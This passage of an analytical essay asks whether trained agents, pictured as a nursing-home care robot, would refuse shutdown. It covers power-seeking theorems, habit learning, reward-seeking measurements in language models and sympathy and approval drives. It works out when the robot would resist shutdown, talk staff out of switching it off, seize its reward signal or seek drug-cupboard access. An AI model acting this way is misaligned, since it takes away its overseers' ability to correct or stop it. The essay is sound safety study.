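Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they pressed the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key, although both earned the same reward. This effect was small. It was larger in a condition where all three pictures shared a correct key and two of them also had a second, equally good key. There, people preferred the shared key. Cutting the time limit from two seconds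 to one made people rely more on the common key, even when it was wrong.

Suppose the care robot does what the staff ask 95% of the time and represents switching off as another case of this. The frequency term divides the odds of refusing by 19. At γ = 0.95, the probability of refusing falls from 0.71 to 0.11 at a temperature of 10, and from 0.95 to 0.51 at a temperature of 3. The robot becomes more obedient even though the rewards for obeying this request haven't changed.

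Changing the rewards in the shutdown case may no longer change which choice this robot favours. At a temperature of 10, refusing becomes the likelier choice only if it is worth about 29 more than complying. The exchange that raised the probability of refusing from 0.475 to 0.63 at γ = 0.9 now raises it only from 0.05 to 0.08, so the theorem's condition fails for that exchange. Changing the rewards for everyday requests would have more effect, because a robot that usually gained by ignoring the staff would come to lean towards refusing.

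### Habits

The frequency term resembles habit, and there is evidence that the brain has a separate mechanism for learning habits. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* presents a model in which a habit system learns to copy the choices of a goal-directed system. The habit system learns from the difference between the action the animal takes and the action it would habitually take, not from reward. In its simplest form, the rule for the care robot would be

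H ← H + α(a − H)

H is how strongly the robot expects itself to comply, α is the learning rate, and a is 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. The part in brackets is the action prediction error. If H starts at 0 and α is 0.1, complying 20 times raises H to 0.88, whatever reward followed.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice. The mice learned to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when they moved to one side. This response shrank as the movement became predictable, and it did not depend significantly on the size of the reward. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there as a mouse made its choice, the mouse increasingly favored that choice as the session went on. Triggering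 the release when the mouse learned the outcome had no such effect.

Reward still determines which habits form. In a computer model by Greenstreet and colleagues, the habit system could not learn the task by itself, because it only repeated its initial random choices. It sped up learning when paired with a reward-based system, and later took over. The mice showed a similar shift. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but consistently affected choices once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

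A different reward function at the start of training could have led to a different habit, so the training process may be retargetable. Once the habit has formed, changing the reward has little effect at first. Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability for the training process, so their theorem could apply to a robot even if its finished habits no longer respond to reward.

Permanent shutdown happens only once, so the robot would have to rely on a habit learned from something similar, such as being switched off every evening. That habit may not transfer reliably. When Greenstreet and colleagues replaced a familiar tone with white noise, the mice made more mistakes and the action prediction error grew. Similarly, a robot that always complies at bedtime might calculate whether to comply when a stranger asks it to switch off at noon. Habits can also make the robot harder for staff to shut down.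 If residents often interrupt the robot while it reads, and it learns to keep reading, it may do the same when asked to shut down.

### Options the robot never considers

A robot that has never refused may not know what would happen if it did. If it learned only from the results of its own actions, as DQN does, no reward for reading after a refusal could affect its choice, and the theorem would not apply. A brain-like learner is less limited because it has a model of the world. It knows what reading is like from ordinary working days, so it can predict that it could keep reading if it stayed on, even if it has never refused.

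The agent still has to think of that option. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the work on limited capacity to cases where an agent has so many possible actions that it considers only a sample. The earlier robot that drew two states at random was more likely to refuse than to comply under all 24 assignments. That result depended on all four states being equally likely to come to mind, but a request to switch off makes the off state hard to overlook.

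Suppose the robot always considers being off, compares it with one activity drawn at random, and takes the better of the two. The robot always complies if being off ranks first among the four states, complies two times out of three if it ranks second, one time out of three if it ranks third, and never if it ranks last. Complying is now more likely for 12 of the 24 assignments and refusing for the other 12, so most assignments no longer favor refusal. Changing the rewards can still change what this robot does, but having three activities no longer gives refusal a three-to-one advantage.

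### Plans that stop short

A robot that plans only a few steps ahead responds to changes in reward within those steps. With γ at 0.99 and a plan that covers five steps of reading, the robot refuses once reading is worth more than about 2.06 per step. A huge reward on the sixth step would make no difference unless the plan included a learned estimate of later rewards.

The theorem can therefore apply to the part of the future that the plan covers, though the tendency may be weaker there. If the robot looks only one step ahead, it compares thanks with scolding, and neither choice is better under a majority of reward functions. If it looks two steps ahead and weighs both steps equally, it makes the same comparison as an optimal robot with γ = 0.5, so it refuses with probability 0.675 when rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

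A robot that plans only a few steps ahead may even tend towards shutdown, as the fatal first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* show. Suppose the robot has four ways to comply and one way to refuse, and it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the five rewards all differ, it complies under four fifths of the ways to assign them to the actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

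### Rules followed without calculation

A robot might also follow a rule of switching off whenever the staff ask it to. Turner and Tadepalli call a choice rule that always gives the same answer "stubborn", and use it as their standard example of a rule that is not retargetable. No reward function makes such a robot refuse, so the theorem does not apply to its choice.

The robot doesn't have to follow the rule every time. Suppose it follows the rule nine times out of ten and otherwise chooses by softmax at a temperature of 3. With γ at 0.95 and the original rewards, it refuses with probability 0.095. That probability can't exceed 0.1 whatever the rewards are, so no exchange of rewards can make refusing the more likely choice.

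A rule that works by adding a bonus to the value of complying is much weaker. If the bonus is 20, then at γ = 0.95 complying is worth 24 and refusing is worth 13, so an optimal robot complies. The two robots behave much the same until the rewards change, but this one refuses once reading is worth more than about 1.58 per step.

A robot that follows a rule without calculating may still have learned that rule through reward. If it learned to obey the staff because they thanked it, a different reward function might have taught it to ignore them. The training process could then be retargetable even though the trained robot's response to a shutdown request is fixed.

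Retargetability always concerns two particular sets of options. The nursing home needs a robot it can redirect from reading to tidying, but it doesn't need one that a change of reward could redirect from switching off to staying on. Turner and Tadepalli are probably right that useful training methods must be flexible about tasks, but that doesn't mean they must be equally flexible about shutdown.

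## What training leaves in the learner

Reward can make the care robot flexible about its tasks without making it want what its reward function rewards. According to Byrnes, reward trains the learner's value estimates, which guide its plans. Whether the robot refuses to switch off therefore depends on which of its concepts have acquired value, and the built-in rewards only partly determine that.

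### How a reward becomes a desire

Suppose the reward function pays 1 whenever the robot sees Anna smile, and that so far it has only seen Anna smile while it was reading to her. Two concepts are then active each time the reward arrives: "Anna is smiling" and "I am reading aloud". A textbook rule from research on animal conditioning updates the value of both:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(r − w₁ − w₂)

Here w₁ is the value of the smile, w₂ is the value of reading aloud, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. If α is 0.1 and both values start at 0, the first reading raises each of them to 0.1 and the second to 0.18. Both values level off at 0.5. If the robot attends more closely to its own reading, so that α is three times as large for that concept, they level off at 0.25 for the smile and 0.75 for the reading.

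Either way, the robot ends up expecting exactly the reward it gets, so no prediction error remains to correct it. But it now values its own reading, which the reward function never rewarded. It will also apply these values in new situations. If Anna moves to another home, the robot may plan to read to her by video, because that plan includes both concepts.

Now the staff propose to switch the robot off for good and have a human carer read to Anna instead. With the two values at 0.5, the robot rates Anna's smile at 0.5 if the carer reads and at 1 if the robot does, so it would rather stay on. It would have judged differently if it had watched the carer read to Anna on alternate days. The first time the carer read, the robot would have expected 0.5 and received 1, and further errors would have moved w₁ towards 1 and w₂ towards 0.

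Experience can correct the robot's wants in this way only while the robot is on and learning. After a permanent shutdown, it receives no reward and so has no error to learn from. The robot may therefore never correct a mistaken estimate of the value of being off.

### Goals that fit the same training

On ordinary days, a robot that values Anna's smile behaves the same as one that values its own reading of that smile. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from this kind of ambiguity in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited during training.

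In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, which it also never visited, and the others lead only to further new states. Training did not depend on the rewards of any of these states, so a goal that fits the training still fits it after those rewards are reshuffled. The set of such goals therefore stays the same under reshuffling, as the theorem on retargetable choice requires.

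The off state counts differently here than in the care robot's table, because the agent collects the off state's reward only once but can collect an activity's reward repeatedly. The comparison therefore depends on the discounted number of visits. If the robot is scolded for one step and then reads forever, the discounted number of visits to reading is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.5.

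The proof starts with a compatible goal under which shutdown is optimal. Under that goal, visiting the off state once is worth at least as much as visiting reading more than once, so being off must have the higher reward. If the two rewards are exchanged, the robot refuses shutdown, because it can then collect the higher reward more than once and would get only the lower one by complying. If *n* activities allow this exchange, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar add that training picks one compatible goal at random, each with the same probability, and conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

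The argument works only if no reward is negative. If every activity is worth −1 per step and being off is worth −2 once, a farsighted robot complies, both before and after an exchange, to escape the activities. The care robot's table doesn't meet this condition because a scolding is worth −6.

The proof also requires the agent to end up somewhere entirely unfamiliar. A care robot that refuses to be switched off and goes back to reading has returned to a state from training, so the reward for reading can't be freely swapped with that of another state. The proof therefore doesn't cover this case, but the robot still refuses under most of the reward assignments consistent with its training. Suppose training has established that the robot prefers reading to tidying and tidying to waiting, but has never involved being off. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four lasting states,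 four fit that ranking, one for each possible rank of the off state. If the robot maximizes average reward, it refuses in three of those four.

### When training includes shutdown

If training had included permanent shutdown and the robot had learned to comply, only the one of those four assignments that ranks being off first would still fit. The share of compatible goals that favor refusing would fall from three quarters to zero. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by definition, because their agent never visited the off state in training.

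Programmers can train a robot on permanent shutdown by saving a copy of it, letting the training episode end in shutdown, and using what happened to update the copy. A brain-like learner might not need such episodes, because its steering system responds to thoughts and so could, in principle, respond to the thought of being off for good.

Switching the robot off every evening would teach it much less. If the residents are asleep, the robot loses nothing by being off until morning, so it complies under any goal that ranks thanks above scolding, however it would respond to a permanent shutdown. Hundreds of obedient evenings therefore rule out almost none of the goals under which it would refuse to be shut down permanently.

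They might still make the robot comply, for a reason the theorem leaves out. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, each new state has its own randomly drawn reward, unrelated to anything the agent has met. A brain-like learner values concepts, and a new situation usually contains familiar ones. If "doing what the staff ask" gained value from all those evenings, that value carries over to the request for a permanent shutdown. The value of "reading to Anna" carries over too, and counts against complying. The robot's choice depends on how strongly each concept comes to mind and how much value it has.

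*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes the theorem as replacing an idealization about optimality with one about compatibility with training, which seems right. Thorstad's objection to equal weights also applies to the random draw, and recent work on language models gives a better idea of what training does instead.

### Selection is not a random draw

Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the last stage with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that is either present or absent in each attempt, the pressure on it is proportional to

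p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the share of attempts that show the trait. If the care robot hums during half its readings, and earns 0.8 on average when it hums and 0.6 when it doesn't, the result is 0.05. Training will make it hum more, even if it only hums when the residents are already in a good mood. If it never hums, p is 0 and so is the pressure. The simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* behaved this way. Traits that went along with reward spread, those that went against it declined, and a trait that no attempt displayed could do neither.

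If nobody in training ever asks the learner to shut down permanently, training puts no direct pressure on its tendency to refuse, although that tendency may change as a side effect of something else.

The formula also shows why the random draw is wrong. Two goals that fit the same training lead to the same actions and earn the same rewards, so the difference in brackets is 0 and selection leaves their proportions roughly where they began. If 95% of the robot's early attempts came from caring about the smile and 5% from caring about its own reading, training that rewards both equally does not push them toward 50% each.

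*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives evidence that starting points matter this much. It predicts how a language model's behaviors change during reinforcement learning from how common each behavior is beforehand and how much advantage it has under the reward function. This worked better than using starting frequency alone, which was informative but missed some dramatic changes. A related equation, with a single constant fitted on one run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

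This is only partly helpful for a brain-like learner, because a language model's starting dispositions come from human writing, while Byrnes's learner begins with almost no knowledge. Its early behavior would come from innate reactions and whatever it happened to try. The same kind of selection could act on it, but nobody has measured the starting frequencies.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

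One possible goal is to get the reward itself, which would fit any training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we shouldn't expect learners to acquire this goal. Turner's test is which one an agent chooses when it can either do the task or get the reward, but not both. If the task is eating pizza, a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses the reward over the pizza.

Getting a lot of reward in training doesn't make an agent one of these. Reward changes the network so that whatever it just did becomes more likely. Suppose the nursing home's office has a button that sends the robot a reward of 10. If the robot has never pressed the button or thought of pressing it, training hasn't reinforced either one, so the robot may keep reading to residents even when the button is nearby and unguarded.

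If Turner is right, the original theorems are much less useful for prediction, because they describe the best policy for a reward function and the trained agent may be pursuing something else. Turner drew this conclusion, and it is the reason for the later verdict that the work on feature-based rewards has little practical bearing on alignment. *The Veto Variable* applies the same caution to the results on retargetability and on training-compatible goals. The caution applies less to the results on training-compatible goals, since Krakovna and Kramar cite Turner's essay and allow for a learned goal that differs from the training reward. But they still assume that the agent has a goal and acts optimally for it.

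In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act without using a model of the world to test plans. Some other systems do search for reward. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* gave the example of AlphaGo-style programs, which search possible moves for the one with the highest reward and then train their quick judgments on the results. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points and noted that AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, does maximise reward in theory, but he did not accept that anyone had thereby produced an architecture that does so.

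Byrnes's learner is outside the scope of Turner's note because it plans with a model. It also never stops learning, and both features bring what it wants closer to its reward function. If it presses the office button by accident, the prediction error of 10 immediately gives the concept of pressing the button a high value, and its planner can then find ways to press it again. A model-free robot would have to press the button by accident many times first. A brain-like robot that overrates its own reading continues to receive corrections after it leaves the factory, whenever the carer makes Anna smile.

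But the planner uses the values the robot has *now*. Before the accident, a robot that wants Anna to enjoy the story has no desire to press the button. If it understands its own design, it may also foresee that pressing the button would leave it caring about little else, and stay out of the office for Anna's sake, much as people avoid a drug they expect to become addicted to. So continued learning moves what the robot wants towards its reward function only through the robot's experiences, and a robot with foresight partly chooses those experiences. Turner's conclusion on this point can therefore hold for a brain-like learner, but for a different reason than the one Turner gives.

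### A test with conflicting beliefs

Until recently this was a dispute about mechanisms. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure reward-seeking in language models. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a grader is whatever scores the model's output. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

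Such cases are hard to count because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so Højmark's team changed the beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 points in the grader's favor. Setting the grader against the developer matters because a model might also write more comprehensions merely from training on many mentions of them, or from inferring that everybody likes them.

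The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from early to late versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. The early version behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. That belief had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise.

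They checked the measure on models whose leanings they already knew. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks, the gap was 86 points, against 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had taken to cheating less strongly. The 33-point gap in the unmodified model shows that a model can lean towards the grader without any special training in cheating.

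*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This single negative result doesn't overturn the finding for o3, whose training may have differed in many ways, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model seek reward.

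It is hard to say how much of this would transfer to the care robot. The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can make a system respond less to the task and more to how the task is scored, the kind of change that Turner's essay gave reasons to doubt. But the result doesn't meet Turner's stricter test, because the definition used by Højmark and colleagues covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

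The source of the reward is also different. Schoen, who co-wrote the study, agrees that the grader in these models' reasoning is not a person who claps or frowns, and adds that it doesn't seem to be any other human authority. In coding tasks, the models look for a literal grading program. The robot gets thanks from people it can see, and a learner that came to care about what those people feel would not show up as a reward-seeker in this sense.

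### Why varied training may matter

Thinking about what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every task, while a habit that works in only one task is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* builds a toy model on this difference. In each attempt at a task, the learner either reasons about reward or relies on a trick specific to that task. It gets better at each approach with practice, and whichever gets more reward becomes more common. Gains in one task partly carry over to others.

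In a simplified version with invented numbers, 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start of training. Reward-seeking earns slightly more than local tricks for the first 30 units of training, after which the tricks earn just as much. If this advantage adds 0.1 to the log-odds of reward-seeking per unit, its share rises to about 17% and stops there. If the learner instead trains on ten tasks at once, and a fifth of each gain in reward-seeking carries over to every other task while the tricks don't carry over, the log-odds rise 2.8 times as fast. Reward-seeking then accounts for about 98% of attempts by the time the tricks catch up.

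In the full model, enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being very rare at first, provided that it has an advantage at the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. The author warns against taking the details seriously, since the model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that skill in one never helps the other. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking.

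Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

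Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward. *Physics of RL* mentions in a footnote that its discussion could equally describe instrumental power-seeking, if that leads to reward in enough of the training. An agent could then pick up power-seeking as a habit of thought because it kept working, and this route doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

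A care robot's training is very varied. It reads, tidies, fetches and talks, and keeping its battery charged is one of the few habits that help with all of these tasks. Suppose the battery dies in the middle of a story. The robot expected a reward of 1 and got nothing, so with α at 0.1, the error lowers the value of every concept active at the time by 0.1, including "losing power". After enough such accidents across enough different tasks, the robot may dislike losing power without having reasoned that it can't read while it is off. But it is also thanked every evening for switching off, which works against this dislike. Its response to a permanent shutdown depends on whether it sees the event as more like a dead battery or more like the evening switch-off.

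### From wanting reward to refusing shutdown

The experiments on o3 concern coding style and honesty, and a model that seeks reward won't necessarily resist shutdown. Redwood Research describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode. A robot like that complies if the episode ends one step after the staff's request, because thanks are worth 10 more than a scolding. If the episode continues and the robot doesn't discount later rewards within it, the robot refuses when more than ten steps of reading remain.

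An agent can also resist shutdown without wanting reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant trained on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its own reward signal. It might instead care about the heart rate, sleep and steps themselves, force the user to exercise without end, and stop the user from turning it off. Leaving its reward signal alone would not make this second assistant safer.

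*The Veto Variable* says it is still an open question whether today's most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as having negative value. Watching a system block its own shutdown wouldn't answer this, because a system that only wanted to finish its task would do the same. With the care robot, one could vary when it is asked to shut down. If it refuses in the middle of a story and complies at the end, it probably wanted to finish the story. If it still refuses at the end, one could offer to have the carer read to Anna from then on. A robot that wants Anna to keep hearing stories should accept, while one that values doing the reading itself, or dislikes being off, should not.

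## What sympathy and the wish for approval favour

The rewards that designers build into the care robot partly determine what it learns to want. Byrnes suggests starting with two that people seem to have, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Neither rewards survival directly, but sympathy gives the robot a reason to stay on whenever people would be better off with it than without it. A wish for approval can favor refusing shutdown or complying with it, depending on the kind of desire it turns into.

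### One circuit, two rewards

Sympathy Reward is positive when the learner thinks a friend feels good and negative when it thinks a friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is also thinking about the learner. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two counterparts for enemies. One makes the learner enjoy their suffering, and the other makes it enjoy picking fights with them. Byrnes would like to leave both counterparts out of a machine, perhaps by making it regard everyone as a friend.

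Sympathy can arise even when the friend is not in the room. Byrnes explains this using fear of spiders. An innate detector can respond to a spider in view, but not to the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. On Byrnes's account, people stay afraid when they close their eyes because learned predictors can trigger the fear by themselves. In the same way, the robot could feel bad about Anna's loneliness while tidying another room.

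*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a circuit that would do this in the brain:

1. Innate detectors respond to a face, voice or touch and switch on a signal that the learner is thinking of another person.
2. That signal briefly turns attention away from the learner's own bodily feelings.
3. Predictors trained on the learner's own feelings now respond to the feeling it associates with the other person, such as stress if that person looks stressed.
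4. The steering system turns the result into reward. A friend's pleasure counts as good and an enemy's as bad, and both count for more if the encounter feels important.

The same circuit would produce the wish for approval, because it responds strongly to eye contact and to a voice that calls for attention. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about the learner, so the learner comes to want that person to feel good about the learner in particular. Someone who barely reacts to people across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would want admiration more than they felt compassion. In a machine with this circuit, the balance between sympathy and the wish for approval would depend on its encounters as well as its code.

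Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but calls the social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has located the neurons for these circuits, though he would look mainly in the hypothalamus. He cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats will choose an arm of a T-shaped maze to help another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes acknowledges that rats could do both without his circuit, since they might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

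In a rival explanation, Beren Millidge argues that empathy arises naturally from ordinary reward learning and did not have to evolve separately for its social benefits. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Suppose the care robot enjoys charging and at first expects a reward of 1 when it sees Anna eat, because eating seems similar to charging. If no reward comes and the learning rate is 0.1, the expected reward falls to about 0.12 after 20 meals. If Byrnes is right, designers who want a sympathetic robot have to put sympathy into its reward function.

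Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* attributes good conduct to a different source, a set of mental mechanisms for learning the rules around us, following them and punishing those who break them. If people follow norms because of such a system, a machine with only Approval Reward might seek praise without acquiring the norms. The brain evidence therefore doesn't show whether rewards for sympathy and approval would be enough to produce good conduct. Designers could still program a machine with both rewards, even if brains work differently, as long as it could recognize what people feel.

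### A kind reason to stay on

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether sympathy is for the other person's sake. La Rochefoucauld thought that even the most disinterested love was a bargain for one's own gain. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, instead defends the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare.

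The two views predict different behaviour at shutdown. Suppose that if the robot shuts down, a human carer will take over and Anna will enjoy the reading twice as much, so her enjoyment counts for 2 per step instead of 1. A robot that wants Anna to be happy values complying at 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ) and refusing at −6 + γ/(1 − γ), so it complies at every γ. A robot that wants its own Sympathy Reward gets none once it is off, because it can no longer think about Anna. It therefore refuses when γ is above the original threshold of 10/11, however good the carer is. Byrnes's distinction between reward and desire allows for Batson's view, since a reward inside the learner can train a desire about somebody else.

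But even a desire for Anna's happiness is a consequentialist desire, one about how the future turns out. Sverdlik (1999), in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, observes that people often present utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, as a statement of an ideal of sympathy. Byrnes also links sympathy to utilitarianism, and accepts that the link has ugly consequences. Sympathy gives people some reason to slip a mood-lifting drug into an unhappy friend's drink, even against the friend's wishes, though other motives usually outweigh it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* predicts that a very powerful machine with sympathy alone might strap everybody to tables and drip heroin into them.

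The care robot has more reason to refuse when it thinks it can do more good. If no carer will replace it and sympathy doubles the reward for reading to 2, its threshold falls from 10/11 to 5/6. If it could also get into the drug cupboard and raise the residents' mood to 3, the threshold would fall to 10/13, or about 0.77, and the robot would benefit from having the key.

Sympathy also makes the robot easier to manipulate. If Anna weeps when the staff ask it to switch off, and her distress cancels 3 of the 4 points of thanks, the gap between thanks and scolding shrinks from 10 to 7 and the threshold falls to 7/8. The robot could also avoid feeling bad for Anna without helping her. Byrnes lists several ways people do this, including thinking about something else, deciding the sufferer is unimportant and persuading themselves she is fine.

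### Winning admirers and taking pride

The wish for approval can also become a consequentialist desire. Suppose the care robot wants only to be well thought of. If it complies, the staff remember it fondly, which it values at 1 per step forever. If it refuses, they dislike it for ten steps, which it values at −1 per step, but then it wins them over and values their good opinion at 2 per step forever. Refusing is better if γ¹⁰ is above 2/3, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.96, because at lower values the greater approval comes too late to make up for the dislike.

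Byrnes worries about the same pattern in a machine asked for advice. If its only goal is for people to be pleased with its answer soon, it will try to please and convince them, whether or not the answer is correct. A longer horizon makes this wish for approval more dangerous, because a machine whose goal is for people to be pleased eventually has a reason to take control and brainwash them, or even to alter their brains so that they can feel more admiration than any human can now.

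Pride works differently, as Byrnes shows in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex greatly admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. If Alex tricked Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, Hugh would approve. But when considering the plan, Alex imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan feels bad before Alex acts, so Alex has a reason to drop it even if the trick is certain to work.

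Byrnes takes the underlying idea from Abram Demski. An agent that wants a high score from its own utility function might rewrite the function, but that plan scores low if the agent judges it with its current function. Similarly, an agent that wants a high score from a person might brainwash that person, but that plan scores low if the person judges it as they are now. When an agent feels pride, the judge is an imagined admirer. If the care robot admires the head nurse and knows that the nurse wants robots to switch off when asked, the plan to refuse and then charm everybody should feel bad as soon as the robot thinks of it.

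The imagined nurse can't judge a plan that the real nurse wouldn't understand. This is a serious problem for a machine that designs new technology, but less so for shutdown, since a nurse can recognise a refusal to shut down. The imagined nurse may also come to differ from the real one, and this weakness is harder to dismiss. One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for building such a machine and was only studying pride as something a brain can do.

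The training could also teach the wrong kind of pride. Suppose the nurse praises the robot ten times, and it looked obedient each time but obeyed only eight times. Under the learning rule that divided value between Anna's smile and the robot's own reading, repeated training moves all the value to looking obedient, because that predicts the praise every time. Byrnes expects this problem when a machine gets its virtues from the people it admires. He thinks it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

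He is more hopeful about virtues that grow from something the learner already enjoys. A machine that hated being confused and loved understanding might admire people who explain things clearly, and come to take pride in doing the same. That pride could make it honest, but not necessarily obedient. For example, a care robot with such pride might openly tell the staff that it intends to stay on.

### Guilt that lasts and guilt that fades

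How long such feelings last matters for the theorems. Suppose sympathy no longer raises the reward for reading, which returns to 1, but the robot feels guilt worth −1.5 at every step after refusing. Each step of reading then gives it a net reward of −0.5. Refusing is worth −6 − 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is below 4 at every γ and falls as the robot looks further ahead.

In the robot's world, though, the staff scold it once and then leave it alone. If its guilt is a prediction of further disapproval, that prediction keeps turning out wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, the guilt shrinks by a tenth each step, from 1.5 to 1.35, then 1.215 and so on. Even over an endless future it adds up to no more than 15, whereas the rewards of reading have no such limit. Refusing is now better when

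γ/(1 − γ) − 1.5γ/(1 − 0.9γ) > 10

This is true when γ is above 20/21, or about 0.95. At that threshold, the reading is worth 20 and the guilt subtracts 10. The remaining 10 equals the difference between thanks and scolding.

| Guilt after refusing | The robot refuses when γ is above |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10/11 |
| 0.5 at every step | 20/21 |
| 1.5 at first, shrinking by a tenth each step | 20/21 |
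| 1 or more at every step | Never |

A one-time pride reward of 10 for complying would also double the gap, raising the threshold to 20/21. A feeling can hold back even the most farsighted robot only if it lasts and reduces the robot's reward per step by at least as much as the robot gains by staying on.

Byrnes's account leaves room for both guilt that fades and guilt that lasts. He says that a learner soon loses a desire that stops predicting reward, which suggests that guilt would fade if nobody ever disapproved again. But the spider example suggests that a thought can keep producing real negative reward without new evidence. For guilt to last, the thought of having refused must itself keep triggering the steering system, rather than just predict another scolding.

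The robot could also avoid thinking about the staff. If it thinks about them in only half its steps, guilt of 1.5 averages 0.75 per step, and it refuses when γ is above 40/41, or about 0.98. To comply at every γ, it would have to feel the guilt in at least two thirds of its steps. The robot has a reason to learn to avoid these thoughts, because it feels better without them.

### Mixing two kinds of desire

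Byrnes thinks a machine could avoid instrumental convergence if it had desires about its conduct as well as about outcomes. He set out an early version of this idea in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021), where he uses "corrigible" to describe a machine that lets people switch it off or change its goals without encouraging them to.

He begins with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, this is as foolish as driving in circles between three cities, Omohundro's example. But a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth is paying a little for entertainment. The argument that such behavior wastes resources assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome.

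Byrnes then imagines a machine that scores each plan separately on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" is important because if the second idea were that humans will *ultimately* be in control, the machine could take power now and hand it back later.

The care robot could compare plans in the same way, by scoring each plan from 0 to 1 for the residents' welfare and for doing what the staff ask, then averaging the two scores.

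| Plan | Residents' welfare | Doing what the staff ask | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refuse | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Talk the staff out of asking, if it regards this as ordinary persuasion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Talk the staff out of asking, if it regards this as manipulation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The robot prefers complying to refusing as long as conduct has more than a third of the weight. It still has a reason to stay on, because it wants the residents to do well, but its other desire outweighs that reason. In Thorstad's terms, staying on would help realize one of the robot's goals, but the robot does not pursue staying on.

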